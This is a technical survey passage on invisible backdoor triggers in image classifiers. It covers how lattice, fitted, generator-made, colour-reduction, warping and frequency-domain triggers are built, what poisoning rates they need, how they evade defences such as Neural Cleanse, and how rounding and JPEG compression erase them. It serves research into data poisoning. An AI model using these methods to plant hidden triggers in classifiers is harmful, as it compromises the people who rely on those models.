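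Backdoor attackers have an easier task. An adversarial example has to cross a class boundary that is already fixed, and rounding can push it back. A backdoor attacker can round the pattern before training, so the network learns the rounded version. When the pictures are already in whole numbers, adding a decimal pattern and rounding gives the same result as adding a rounded pattern:

round(x + v) = x + round(v)

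Apart from clipping and ties at exactly half a level, nothing further happens to the trigger when the attacker saves the picture.

### Triggers that no file can hold

A researcher can easily run a backdoor experiment without encountering this limit. The program loads a picture, divides its values by 255, adds the trigger and passes the result directly to the network. If the trigger's amplitude is 0.001, each changed value moves by about a quarter of a grey level. The network may well learn this change, so the researcher could record a high success rate for a trigger that would vanish if the picture were saved in an 8-bit file.

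How much the 8-bit limit matters depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who poisons a public dataset has to supply image files, so the limit applies. Someone who trains the classifier for the victim can use fractional pixel values during training, but usually still has to present the trigger in an ordinary image later. Only an attacker who has broken into the victim's software and can alter the numbers between the file and the network escapes the limit entirely.

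Xiang and colleagues allowed fractional pixel values in the detection paper, first posted in 2019. Rounding to whole grey levels would have made almost no difference to their local trigger, since it would move a change of 76.5 levels by only half a level. But it would reduce the chessboard trigger from 1.3 levels to 1, which lowers its L2 norm from 0.2 to 0.15 and removes about 40 per cent of its energy.

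Rounding would affect their tests of weaker chessboards more. Any chessboard with a norm below about 0.077 changes pixel values by less than half a grey level, so it would disappear when the image is saved to an 8-bit file. Every chessboard with a norm between 0.077 and 0.23 would become the same one-level pattern. The success rates for the weakest chessboards therefore show what a network can learn from unrounded pixel values, and no attacker could reproduce them with 8-bit files.

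The attacks in the 2020 reverse-engineering paper avoid this problem by using whole grey levels, but the paper's defence still allows fractional grey levels when it searches for the trigger. It can do this because the estimated pattern goes directly into the network and never has to be saved as an 8-bit image.

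## Fixed lattices and masks fitted to a model

An attacker can draw a chessboard or a grid of random signs without using a classifier. With access to a classifier, the attacker can instead compute a pattern that the network already tends to classify as the target class. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches on German traffic signs, with an amplitude of 10 grey levels for both.

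### The two triggers

The fixed trigger is a lattice, which Xiang and colleagues later reused as pattern B. The attacker divides the picture into cells of r × r pixels, picks one position at random and raises the pixel at that position in every cell by c grey levels:

vᵢⱼ = c if (i + i₀) mod r = 0 and (j + j₀) mod r = 0, and vᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise

Here i₀ and j₀ set the position within the cell. With r = 2, the lattice changes a quarter of the pixels.

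The second trigger is a mask fitted to a surrogate model. Write g(x) for the surrogate's score for the target class minus its score for the source class, so that g is negative as long as the surrogate prefers the source class. If w is the gradient of g, a small change r to the picture gives g(x + r) ≈ g(x) + w·r. The smallest change, by L2 norm, that brings g up to zero is

r = |g(x)| · w / ‖w‖₂²

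The attacker starts with an empty mask and goes through the pictures of the source class one by one. If the surrogate does not yet classify a picture as the target class when the current mask is added, the attacker computes r for that picture and adds it to the mask. Computing r takes several steps because the network is not linear. The attacker then clips every value of the mask to between −10 and +10, which keeps the mask inside an L-infinity ball, the set of all patterns with an amplitude of at most 10. Repeating this over the whole class several times produces one mask for all its pictures.

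In a linear model, a mask of amplitude m raises g the most when every change has the same sign as its weight, for a total of m·Σ|wᵢ|. A pattern with random signs typically moves g by only m·√(Σwᵢ²), because most of its changes cancel. If all 3,072 weights of a 32 × 32 colour picture were equally large, the fitted mask would have about 55 times the effect of a random one. The real advantage is smaller, since the surrogate's weights differ from the victim's.

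Poisoning lets the mask work at a smaller amplitude than it would need to cross the class boundary on its own. Liao and colleagues found that, on classifiers without a backdoor, the mask succeeded only 1.6 per cent of the time at an amplitude of 10 and needed an amplitude of 40 to reach 90.8 per cent.

### Results on traffic signs

The attacker had to make the classifier confuse five pairs of signs, one pair at a time. Some pairs look alike, such as "keep right" and "keep left", and others do not, such as "yield" and "dangerous curve to the right". The surrogate was LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, and the victim model was a different small network.

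In the first setting, the victim trained from scratch. The attacker either had the victim's training data or had to use a separate set about a tenth as large, both to train the surrogate and to make the poisoned images. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the five pairs, by the number of poisoned images:

| Trigger | Training data known | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
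| Fitted mask | Yes | 94.8 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| Fitted mask | No | 88.1 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| Lattice | Yes | 72.1 | 62.9 | 93.2 | 88.2 |
| Lattice | No | 22.0 | 48.0 | 54.5 | 50.9 |

When the attacker had no access to the training data, the fitted mask's success rate passed 90 per cent with 6,000 poisoned images, or 2.8 per cent of the training set. Liao and colleagues give 88.2 per cent as the lattice's best result, but their table lists 93.2 per cent with 8,000 poisoned images. The lattice's success rate also rises and falls as the number of poisoned images grows, so chance probably plays a large part.

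The lattice did far worse when the attacker lacked the training data, although the pattern does not depend on any data. Liao and colleagues think the network needs to see the lattice on many different pictures, or it memorises the poisoned images instead. The size of the attacker's separate set supports this explanation. It averaged only about 550 pictures per class, so 6,000 poisoned images of one sign must have included each picture many times.

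That set may also have contained altered copies of the victim's pictures, because Liao and colleagues enlarged the collection sixfold with rotated, scaled and shifted copies before dividing it.

In the second setting, the victim already had a trained network and updated it with new data. The attacker put 4 to 10 poisoned images in each batch of 128. With 10 per batch, the mask succeeded 91.5 to 96.0 per cent of the time and the lattice 80.6 to 87.7 per cent. With 4 per batch, the lattice's success rate fell to about 51 per cent, while the mask's stayed at 85 per cent or above. The lattice also lowered clean accuracy more, by up to 3.2 points compared with 1.2 for the mask. Fitting the mask to the victim's own network instead of a surrogate raised its success rate by only about 2 to 4 points at 10 images per batch.

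On other datasets, fitting the mask to the model made no difference or was unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, the lattice and the fitted mask both succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time. On MNIST, a lattice of one grey level succeeded nearly every time after only 10 poisoned images, so Liao and colleagues did not try the mask there. In the six-pattern test by Xiang and colleagues, the lattice worked at 3 grey levels on CIFAR-10. The traffic-sign network had only six filters in its first layer and trained for at most 20 passes through the data, which may be why a lattice of 10 grey levels worked so poorly on it.

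### Amplitudes of 6 and 10

Liao and colleagues also varied the amplitude from 4 to 10 in the updating setting. The mask's success rose steadily with amplitude, while the lattice's fluctuated. With 10 poisoned images per batch, a mask of amplitude 6 did about as well as a lattice of amplitude 10.

Fitting made the trigger's amplitude 40 per cent smaller, but its L2 norm may be larger. If the lattice changes all three channels, it alters 768 values by 10 grey levels each, for a norm of 277 and a PSNR of 34.2 decibels. The mask can alter all 3,072 values, so at an amplitude of 6 its norm could be as high as 333 and its PSNR as low as 32.6 decibels. In the main comparison, too, the mask could have up to twice the lattice's norm at the same amplitude. Some of the mask's advantage may therefore come from changing more values rather than from fitting.

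### Training the trigger and the classifier together

Liao's attacker fits the mask first and poisons the data afterwards. An attacker who controls the training can adjust the trigger and the classifier to each other. Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA*, used a second network, a generator g, that computes a different noise pattern for every picture:

T(x) = x + g(x), with ‖g(x)‖∞ ≤ ε

They trained the two networks in alternation for 50 passes through the data. The classifier learned to label clean pictures correctly and triggered ones as the target class, and the generator learned to make the second task easier. They then fixed the generator and trained only the classifier.

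With ε = 0.005 on the 0–1 scale, or about 1.3 grey levels, the attack succeeded essentially every time on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Forty people who knew how the attack worked tried to tell clean signs from triggered ones and were wrong 50.4 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Doan and colleagues saw no significant difference in performance for values of ε from 0.001 to 0.1. Changes of 0.001 would disappear on rounding to 8 bits. At 0.005, rounding would leave changes of 0 or 1 grey level, much like those from the generator that Zhong and colleagues designed for whole numbers.

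Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *DEFEAT*, also alternated between trigger and classifier, but learned a single pattern φ for all pictures. They minimised

loss(f(x + φ), t) + max(‖φ‖₂ − ε, 0)

where t is the target class. The second term penalises an L2 norm above ε. They also attached small classifiers to the network's hidden layers and penalised any difference between their outputs for a clean picture and for the same picture with the trigger. This makes the backdoor harder to find by looking inside the network.

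With 10 per cent of the training images poisoned, DEFEAT succeeded 98.8 to nearly 100 per cent of the time. But its trigger was not always faint. The PSNR was 37.5 decibels on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, 30.3 on traffic signs and only 21.3 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure implies a norm of about 4.8, although Zhao and colleagues set ε to 1. A penalty like DEFEAT's can let a pattern exceed its budget, which the clipping in Liao's method prevents.

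### Poisoned images with correct labels

Fitting helps most when the attacker cannot change labels, since a network can recognise a correctly labelled bird without any trigger. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, therefore looked for a pattern that makes a bird look even more like a bird to a surrogate f:

minimise over δ: Σ loss(f(x + δ), t), for all x in the target class, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

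Liao's mask pushes source-class pictures towards the boundary with the target class, whereas Narcissus pushes pictures already in the target class further inside it. The Narcissus attacker needs no pictures from the victim's other classes. To attack a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zeng and colleagues trained a surrogate model on a different public collection, briefly retrained it on CIFAR-10 birds and then adjusted the pattern in 1,000 steps. They added the pattern to a few bird pictures without changing their labels. At test time, they tripled its amplitude to 48 grey levels.

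With just 25 poisoned images among 50,000, the attack succeeded 97.4 per cent of the time. The table compares it with a corner patch and a blended picture at the same poisoning rate:

| Trigger | Labels | Success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | Correct | 97.4 |
| Corner patch | Changed | 88.1 |
| Blended picture | Changed | 78.0 |
| Corner patch | Correct | 2.6 |
| Blended picture | Correct | 1.4 |

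On TinyImageNet, Narcissus reached a success rate of 85.8 per cent with 50 poisoned images, while the patch and the blended picture stayed below 1 per cent even with changed labels. An amplitude of 48 at test time is large enough that someone inspecting incoming images might notice it. With a limit of 2 grey levels on the pattern, the success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped to about 31 per cent.

A more direct measure of what fitting adds comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. Their attack, Grond, adds a pattern of at most 8 grey levels to correctly labelled CIFAR-10 birds. They fit the pattern on a surrogate so that it pushes training pictures in general towards the target class. With 5 per cent of the training set poisoned, they compared it with two other kinds of noise under the same limit and with the same training:

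| Noise of at most 8 grey levels | Success, % |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.3 |
| Fitted to each picture separately | 69.3 |
| One pattern fitted to all pictures | 98.0 |

One shared pattern probably works better than separate ones because the change is the same every time. Random patterns can still work as triggers, despite the result for random noise. Wang and colleagues' pattern of random signs succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time at 4 grey levels, but they changed the labels.

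Grond also needs control of the training. After every pass through the data, Xu and colleagues estimate how strongly each neuron could react to a change in its input and reset the weights of the most sensitive ones to the layer's average. This spreads the backdoor over many neurons instead of a conspicuous few. The resets are meant to help the backdoor withstand defences, and the trigger works without them. On one network, the success rate was about 97 per cent with or without the resets. After a defence that retrains the network, the success rate was 92.0 per cent with them and 2.4 per cent without.

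### A separate trigger for each of 1,000 classes

These attacks each target one class at a time. The 2026 attack *IU* instead gives each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet its own faint trigger, so the attacker can choose any class at test time. Poisoning hundreds of images per class would affect a large share of the training set, and *IU* avoids this by making the triggers of similar classes resemble each other.

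The attacker takes a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and summarises each class as a string of 50 ones and zeros, based on how the network represents its pictures. Classes whose strings differ in fewer than five places become neighbours in a graph, with stronger links between closer neighbours. A graph convolutional network, which mixes information between linked points, then produces one noise pattern of 224 × 224 pixels per class. Its training minimises

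0.99 · max(0, p − PSNR) + 0.01 · loss(f(x + T), t)

where T is the trigger for class t, f is the ready-made ResNet-18 and p is the PSNR threshold. The first term is zero once the trigger is faint enough. The attacker adds the finished triggers to a few training pictures and changes their labels.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over all target classes. On ImageNet, the three poisoning rates correspond to 2, 5 and 8 images per class. The vision transformer is a network that compares patches of an image with one another instead of sliding filters across it.

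| Poisoning rate | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, vision transformer | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 72.0 | 79.4 | 5.1 | 23.3 |
| 0.39% | 85.8 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 35.8 |
| 0.62% | 93.8 | 93.8 | 75.4 | 72.0 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.62 per cent, the success rate was 93.1 per cent with a PSNR threshold of 26 decibels, 91.3 per cent with 30 and 82.0 per cent with 34. The abstract reports 91.3 per cent for a poisoning rate of 0.16 per cent, but the results show only about 72 per cent at that rate. A trigger at 30 decibels is also less faint than the chessboard at 45. It changes a typical pixel value by about 8 grey levels, compared with about 5 at 34 decibels.

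Removing the links between classes cut the success rate at 30 decibels from 91.3 to 15.1 per cent. This dependence on links probably also explains the poor results on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include few similar ones to learn from.

### The price of fitting

A lattice takes one line of arithmetic. For a fitted trigger, the attacker first needs a surrogate model. Training the one for Grond on CIFAR-10 took 200 passes through the training data, as many as for the victim's own network. *IU* used a downloaded surrogate, but its trigger generator still took an hour and 44 minutes to train on an H100, a powerful graphics processor. This work is done only once and is modest for a serious attacker. Afterwards, adding the pattern takes as little computation as adding a lattice, except in LIRA, where the generator has to run on every new picture.

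It is harder to assess how much the triggers depend on the surrogate. Zeng and colleagues paired three surrogate designs with three victim designs, and the success rates ranged from 82 to 100 per cent. The surrogate's quality mattered more than whether its design matched the victim's. GoogLeNet, the most accurate of the three surrogates, gave at least 99.5 per cent against every victim. But all three were convolutional networks. When *IU* transferred triggers from a convolutional network to a vision transformer, they almost stopped working at the lowest poisoning rate, and poisoning more images only partly restored the success rate.

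A fitted trigger can also be more fragile than a fixed lattice. When Liao and colleagues blurred the test images with a 5 × 5 filter, the success rate of the mask at amplitude 6 fell by 34.6 per cent, while the lattice at amplitude 10 was nearly unaffected. The lattice result is surprising because a strong blur of that width would reduce a pattern that repeats every two pixels to little more than an even brightening of about 2.5 grey levels. Either the blur was mild or the network had learned to respond to the brightening. An attacker who expects blurring can blur the poisoned training images as well.

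Narcissus has a related weakness. Its pattern contains so much fine detail that a detector trained to find it caught every poisoned image. Zeng and colleagues restricted the pattern to smooth changes, which cut the detection rate to 59 per cent. The smoother trigger still succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time, but with 16 times as many poisoned images.

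## Colour reduction and warping: triggers that depend on the image

A lattice or a fitted mask is a list of numbers that the attacker adds to every picture. An attacker can instead apply one operation T to every picture, such as storing fewer colours or bending the image slightly. The pixel changes are then

R(x) = T(x) − x

and they differ from picture to picture. As Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, point out, a fixed pattern is just a special case of such an operation. The generator in LIRA also computed a different change for each picture, but the attacker had to train it first. BppAttack needs only a formula.

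### Fewer levels in each channel

BppAttack moves every 8-bit value to the nearest of 2ᵈ evenly spaced levels, where d is the new number of bits:

T(x) = round( x/255 · (2ᵈ − 1) ) / (2ᵈ − 1) · 255

The default, d = 5, gives 32 levels separated by 31 equal steps of 255/31 ≈ 8.2 grey values, so no value is more than about 4.1 from its nearest level. The levels are 0, 8.2, 16.5, 24.7 and so on, which an 8-bit file rounds to 0, 8, 16 and 25. For example, 11 becomes 8 and 14 becomes 16. If the errors are spread evenly between −4.1 and +4.1, their mean square is 8.2²/12 ≈ 5.6, which gives a PSNR of about 40.6 decibels.

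In a smooth area such as a clear sky, rounding alone turns a gradual change in brightness into visible bands. BppAttack avoids this with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, a method from 1976 that passes each pixel's rounding error to neighbours it has not yet processed. According to Visgraf's *Floyd-Steinberg Dithering*, the pixel to the right receives 7/16 of the error, and the pixels below left, directly below and below right receive 3/16, 5/16 and 1/16 respectively.

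Take a row of four pixels that all have the value 11. Rounding alone would turn all four into 8.2. The table shows what happens with dithering if no error arrives from the row above:

| Pixel | Value plus error from the left | Nearest level | Error | Passed to the right (7/16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 8.2 | +2.8 | +1.2 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 8.2 | +4.0 | +1.7 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 16.5 | −3.7 | −1.6 |
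| 4 | 9.4 | 8.2 | +1.2 | +0.5 |

The row now averages 10.3, much closer to 11 than 8.2 is, and the rest of the error goes to the row below. From a normal distance the eye blends the pixels and sees almost the original brightness, which makes the trigger harder to see. But the third pixel has risen by 5.5 grey levels, more than the 4.1 that rounding alone allows. A pixel can receive up to 4.1 from its neighbours and then move another 4.1 to the nearest level, so dithering doubles the largest possible change to about 8.2.

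Wang, Zhai and Ma tested the attack on digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and faces, and it succeeded at least 99.8 per cent of the time on each. They also explained to 40 people how the attack works, then showed them 25 clean and 25 triggered traffic signs, mixed together. The participants were wrong 49.4 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

### Why ordinary training struggles with it

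The attacker had to control the training to get these results. Wang, Zhai and Ma found that a network had difficulty learning the trigger with cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective, which compares the network's output with the label one picture at a time. They attributed this to how small the changes were.

Size is probably only part of the reason, since networks learned a chessboard pattern with a strength of only one grey level in ordinary training. Unlike the chessboard, colour reduction raises a given pixel in some pictures and lowers it in others, depending on its original value, so the changes average out to almost nothing over many pictures. The network has to detect either that the values fall on 32 particular levels or that dithering has left a fine speckle in smooth areas.

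At d = 7 the levels are about 2 apart, and in an 8-bit file they are the even numbers in the lower half of the scale and the odd numbers in the upper half. This makes the trigger nearly the same as the odd-even trigger, which an ordinary network failed to learn from poisoned images. Even with the special training, BppAttack's success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed high only up to 6 bits and fell at 7.

That training combines contrastive learning with adversarial examples. Contrastive learning pulls together the network's internal representations of pictures that share a label and pushes the others apart. The attacker also computes adversarial examples that the network assigns to the target class, and uses them as negative examples. The network thus learns to ignore other small changes and respond only to the colour reduction. Wang, Zhai and Ma compared this training with ordinary training on detection,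 not on how often the attack succeeded. Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for a small change leading to one class, flagged the ordinarily trained network but not the one trained with the contrastive method.

An independent test by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, gave much less favourable results after poisoning 2.5 per cent of CIFAR-10. BppAttack succeeded only 12.5 per cent of the time, even though the attacker changed labels and controlled the training. Five-bit reduction with correct labels and ordinary training succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time. The low poisoning rate may explain much of the gap between these results and the original ones, because the original experiments also had low success rates when few training pictures carried the trigger.

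A coarser reduction is easier to learn. Wu and colleagues reduced one colour channel to about eight levels, roughly 32 grey levels apart, and left the other two channels unchanged. This altered pixel values in the reduced channel by up to 16 before dithering. With correct labels and ordinary training, the attack succeeded 68.6 per cent of the time in the blue channel, 72.2 per cent in the green and 84.1 per cent in the red. They considered only the blue version stealthy, because the eye is least sensitive to blue.

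### Bending the picture

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, moved the picture's contents instead of changing its colours. They built a warping field, which gives every pixel a small horizontal and vertical shift, in four steps:

1. Place a grid of k × k control points over the picture and draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each, one per direction.
2. Divide all the numbers by their average absolute value and multiply them by a strength s.
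3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points to get a shift for every pixel.
4. Limit the shifts so that no pixel takes its colour from outside the picture.

The attacker generates the field once and uses it on every picture. With the default k = 4, the field depends on only 32 random numbers. By the paper's description, the default strength, s = 0.5, moves control points by an average of half a pixel in each direction, and by little more than one pixel at most. Nguyen and Tran found the effect almost invisible for k below 6 and s below 0.75. When either was very small, the attack succeeded less often.

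They also controlled the training. In each round, they gave about 10 per cent of the pictures the warp and the target label. They gave another 20 per cent the same warp with random noise added to the shifts, and kept the correct labels. Without this "noise mode", the attack succeeded about as often, but the networks had learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. One likely artefact is a slight blur, because a shifted point usually falls between pixels and the software averages the nearest ones. The pictures with noisy warps are also blurred but keep their correct labels, so blur alone no longer predicts the target class.

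The table sets the two attacks side by side, using the figures that Wang, Zhai and Ma give for both:

| Pictures | BppAttack: success, % | BppAttack: clean accuracy lost, points | WaNet: success, % | WaNet: clean accuracy lost, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8 | 0.3 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 0.3 | 99.6 | 0.7 |
| Traffic signs | 100.0 | 0.1 | 98.8 | 0.3 |
| Faces | 100.0 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 |

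On CIFAR-10, WaNet's attack success rate averaged 99.4 per cent across eight random warping fields, with a spread of only 0.2 points, so its success does not depend on choosing a particular field. The network also distinguished the attacker's warp from noisy versions of it, classifying 93.6 per cent of images with noisy warps correctly. When Nguyen and Tran photographed 50 warped pictures on a screen, 48 still activated the backdoor.

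People found warping easier to spot than colour reduction. In Nguyen and Tran's test, 40 trained participants mistook 38.6 per cent of the warped traffic signs for clean ones. The signs they caught most often had a circle that was not quite round or a straight edge that curved slightly. Such flaws would be much harder to notice on a frog, which has no standard outline.

### Half a pixel at an edge

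If the software takes a pixel's new value from a point a fraction δ of the way to its right-hand neighbour, then

x′ⱼ = (1 − δ)xⱼ + δxⱼ₊₁, so the change is δ(xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ)

The change in a pixel's value depends on the contrast between neighbouring pixels as well as on the size of the shift. In a sky where neighbouring pixels differ by 2 grey levels, a shift of half a pixel changes values by 1. At the edge of a sign, where the pixels are 210, 210, 50 and 50, the same shift gives 210, 130, 50 and 50, so the second pixel falls by 80 grey levels. That is as large as the change in the square trigger used by Xiang and colleagues, but a viewer sees only an edge that is slightly softer and half a pixel further left.

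If such an edge runs from top to bottom of a CIFAR-10 image, the shift changes 32 pixels in all three channels. The L2 norm of the change is 80 · √96 ≈ 784 grey levels, ten times that of the two-level chessboard, and the PSNR is only 25.1 decibels. Amplitude, L2 and PSNR are all computed from differences between pixels at the same position, so a displaced edge produces a large error.

*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) measured this effect on adversarial examples made by deforming pictures instead of adding noise. On ImageNet, the largest shift in a picture averaged 0.56 to 0.60 pixels, depending on the network. The largest change in a pixel value averaged 48 to 52 grey levels, but the examples shown in the paper do not look different from the originals. The paper therefore measures a deformation by its largest shift. This is a better measure for warps than the change in pixel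 values, but it does not account for whether the shift bends a straight line or only moves some leaves.

### Hidden strings and cosine waves

ISSBA, which Abad and colleagues tested under the name SSBA, hides a short text in each picture. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained two networks together. An encoder takes a picture and a text and produces a nearly identical picture, and a decoder learns to recover the text from it. The encoder learns to place the text where it distorts each picture least. Once the encoder is trained, the attacker only has to poison data, and the victim trains the classifier as usual.

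With 10 per cent of the training images poisoned, ISSBA succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time on 200 ImageNet classes and every time on faces. On ImageNet the changes were not especially small, with a PSNR of 27.2 decibels, equivalent to a typical change of 11 grey levels, and a largest change that averaged 83. A patch blended in at 10 per cent had a better PSNR of 45.8 decibels, but Li, Li and colleagues still found it quite obvious, especially on dark backgrounds.

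FTrojan, introduced in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021), adds its trigger using the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform rewrites a block of pixels as a sum of cosine waves from coarse to fine. FTrojan separates each picture into brightness and two colour channels and changes only the colour, because the eye is less sensitive to fine changes there. In each 32 × 32 block, it raises the strength of two waves in both colour channels, then converts the result back into pixels. One wave repeats about every four pixels. The other is the finest possible and changes sign at every pixel, forming a coloured chessboard that fades towards the edges of the block.

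On CIFAR-10, the attack raised each wave by 30 units. With the usual scaling, this changes a colour channel by at most about 1.9 per wave. The PSNR was 40.9 decibels. With 5 per cent of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.97 per cent of the time.

The trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 depended on the wave used, at 99.9 per cent for one fine wave but only 13.7 per cent for a coarser one. This fits the results of Flynn and colleagues. Photographs have most of their energy in the coarse waves, as *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) also notes, so a small addition there is easily lost. The same property can expose the trigger. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) notes that FTrojan's additions are visible in a map of the frequencies.

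FTrojan's pixel changes do not depend on the picture, even though it works through a transform. The transform is linear, so adding a fixed amount to two waves adds the same pattern to every block. Wang, Yao and colleagues note that the attacker can compute this pattern once and add it to each picture. Apart from rounding and clipping, FTrojan is therefore an additive global pattern like the chessboard.

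### Global and local without a fixed pattern

Xiang and colleagues distinguished global from local patterns by the norms of a fixed pattern v. When the trigger is an operation, the norms are those of R(x), so they vary with the image. Five-bit reduction without dithering changes about seven in eight values in an ordinary photograph but none in an image that already uses only the 32 levels it allows, and warping does not change an image of a blank wall.

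BppAttack still fits the global type fairly well, because it makes small changes almost everywhere, and Wu and colleagues classify it that way. WaNet fits neither type. It shifts the whole picture, which changes too many values for a local pattern, and the changes along edges are too large for a global one.

Whether a trigger is local or global can also depend on how one describes the picture. In each colour channel, FTrojan changes two of a block's 1,024 wave strengths, which is as local as changing two pixels, but the change spreads over nearly all the pixels. On larger pictures, the attacker does not need to change every block. On ImageNet pictures of 49 blocks, changing nine gave a success rate of 90.6 per cent, while changing four gave only 15.5 per cent.

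The term "sample-specific" is also unclear. Li, Li and colleagues use it for attacks in which no two pictures carry the same trigger. They exclude blending because the blended picture t is always the same, even though the pixel change, a(t − x), differs between pictures. By that reasoning, BppAttack also has a fixed trigger, because its rounding rule is fixed.

A more useful test is to add the pixel changes computed for one picture to another. When Li, Li and colleagues did this with ISSBA, the success rate fell from 99.5 to 23.3 per cent on ImageNet but was still 98.1 per cent on faces. They suggest the rate stayed high on faces because faces resemble one another. The network trained on faces had therefore learned something close to a shared pattern, even though the encoder computed a separate change for each picture.

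WaNet without noise mode gave a similar result. Nguyen and Tran used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a trigger from a network trained this way and obtained a few scattered points, a small fixed pattern that the attacker had not designed. With noise mode, the reconstructed trigger was about as large as the one from a clean network.

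## What image compression does to faint triggers

An 8-bit PNG file restricts a trigger to whole grey levels but stores those levels exactly. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, is lossy, so the decoded picture differs slightly from the original. Anyone who adds pictures to a collection of JPEG files, such as ImageNet, has to compress them too, which may erase a faint trigger.

### How JPEG discards detail

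JPEG software first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually halves the width and height of the colour channels. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which FTrojan also uses, to each block. The ITU, the UN agency that publishes the JPEG standard, gives the strength of the wave with u half-cycles across the block and v half-cycles down it as

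S(v, u) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ s(y, x) · cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

Here s(y, x) is the pixel value in row y and column x, minus 128. The sum runs over all 64 pixels. C is 1/√2 when its index is 0, and 1 otherwise. The 64 strengths for each block are called coefficients.

Most of the loss comes from the next step, when the software divides each coefficient by a step size Q and rounds the result:

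stored value = round(S / Q), decoded coefficient = Q · stored value

Any coefficient smaller than half its step becomes zero. The ITU's example table for brightness has steps from 10 to 121, with small ones for coarse waves and large ones for fine waves. The finest wave, with u = v = 7, has a step of 99.

The quality setting in photo software scales this table. Skia, an open-source graphics library, uses the same rule as libjpeg, a widely used JPEG library. For a quality q of 50 or more, the rule is

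step = whole part of (table value · (200 − 2q) + 50) / 100

The finest wave therefore has a step of 99 at quality 50, 50 at quality 75, 20 at quality 90 and 10 at quality 95.

### A chessboard of one grey level

The chessboard pattern that Xiang and colleagues used raises every other pixel by two grey levels. This is the same as brightening the whole image by one level, then raising those pixels by one and lowering the rest by one.

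For a chessboard, the double sum is the product of a horizontal and a vertical sum. For the finest wave, both are equal to

Σ (−1)ˣ · cos((2x + 1)7π/16) = 2 · (0.195 + 0.556 + 0.831 + 0.981) ≈ 5.13

The finest coefficient is therefore ¼ · 5.13² ≈ 6.6. It contains about two thirds of the pattern's energy, and no other coefficient is larger than 2.4.

In a flat area, the picture adds nothing to this coefficient. At quality 90, 6.6/20 = 0.33 rounds to zero and the chessboard disappears. At quality 95, 6.6/10 = 0.66 rounds to 1, which decodes to a coefficient of 10, so the pattern survives but changes shape. The middle 4 × 4 pixels of each block alternately rise and fall by 2 grey levels, the ring of pixels around them does the same by 1, and the outermost pixels don't change.

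Part of the pattern can survive compression at quality 90 in textured blocks. If the picture's own finest coefficient in a block is 5, it rounds to zero without the trigger, but the trigger raises it to 11.6, which rounds up to a full step of 20. Across many strongly textured blocks, the trigger pushes about a third of these coefficients over a rounding threshold, so its average effect remains there, but it is lost in smooth blocks.

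The table shows the weakest chessboard pattern that leaves any trace in a flat area after compression. Strength is the number of grey levels added to or subtracted from each pixel. The finer pattern alternates every pixel, and the coarser one alternates every two pixels.

| JPEG quality | Step for the finest wave | Chessboard of single pixels | Chessboard of 2 × 2 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99 | 8 | 4 |
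| 75 | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| 85 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| 90 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 95 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

### Three attacks on compressed pictures

In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) compressed both clean and poisoned pictures before the victim trained on them. They used CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and celebrity faces in eight classes, all at 64 × 64 pixels, with four classifiers. They tested six codecs (compression methods): JPEG, JPEG 2000, BPG and three learned codecs, which use neural networks instead of a fixed transform. The main results come from a learned codec called Mbt-2018.

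FTrojan, which adds fine colour waves, poisoned 5 per cent of the training pictures. BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels, poisoned 20 per cent, and WaNet, which warps the picture, poisoned 10 per cent. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Classifier and codec | FTrojan | BppAttack | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression, original experiments | 99.97 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
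| ResNet-18, Mbt-2018 | 12.5 | 44.2 | 77.6 |
| ResNet-18, JPEG | 10.8 | 43.9 | 73.3 |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18, Mbt-2018 | 11.1 | 16.2 | 51.3 |
| SENet, Mbt-2018 | 11.1 | 16.1 | 28.1 |
| MobileNetV2, Mbt-2018 | 10.7 | 13.1 | 16.7 |

Li and colleagues describe the uncompressed rates only as high, so the figures in the first row come from the papers that introduced or compared the attacks. The set-ups differ, so compression may not account for the whole drop. BppAttack, for instance, did badly even without compression when Wu and colleagues poisoned only 2.5 per cent of the training set.

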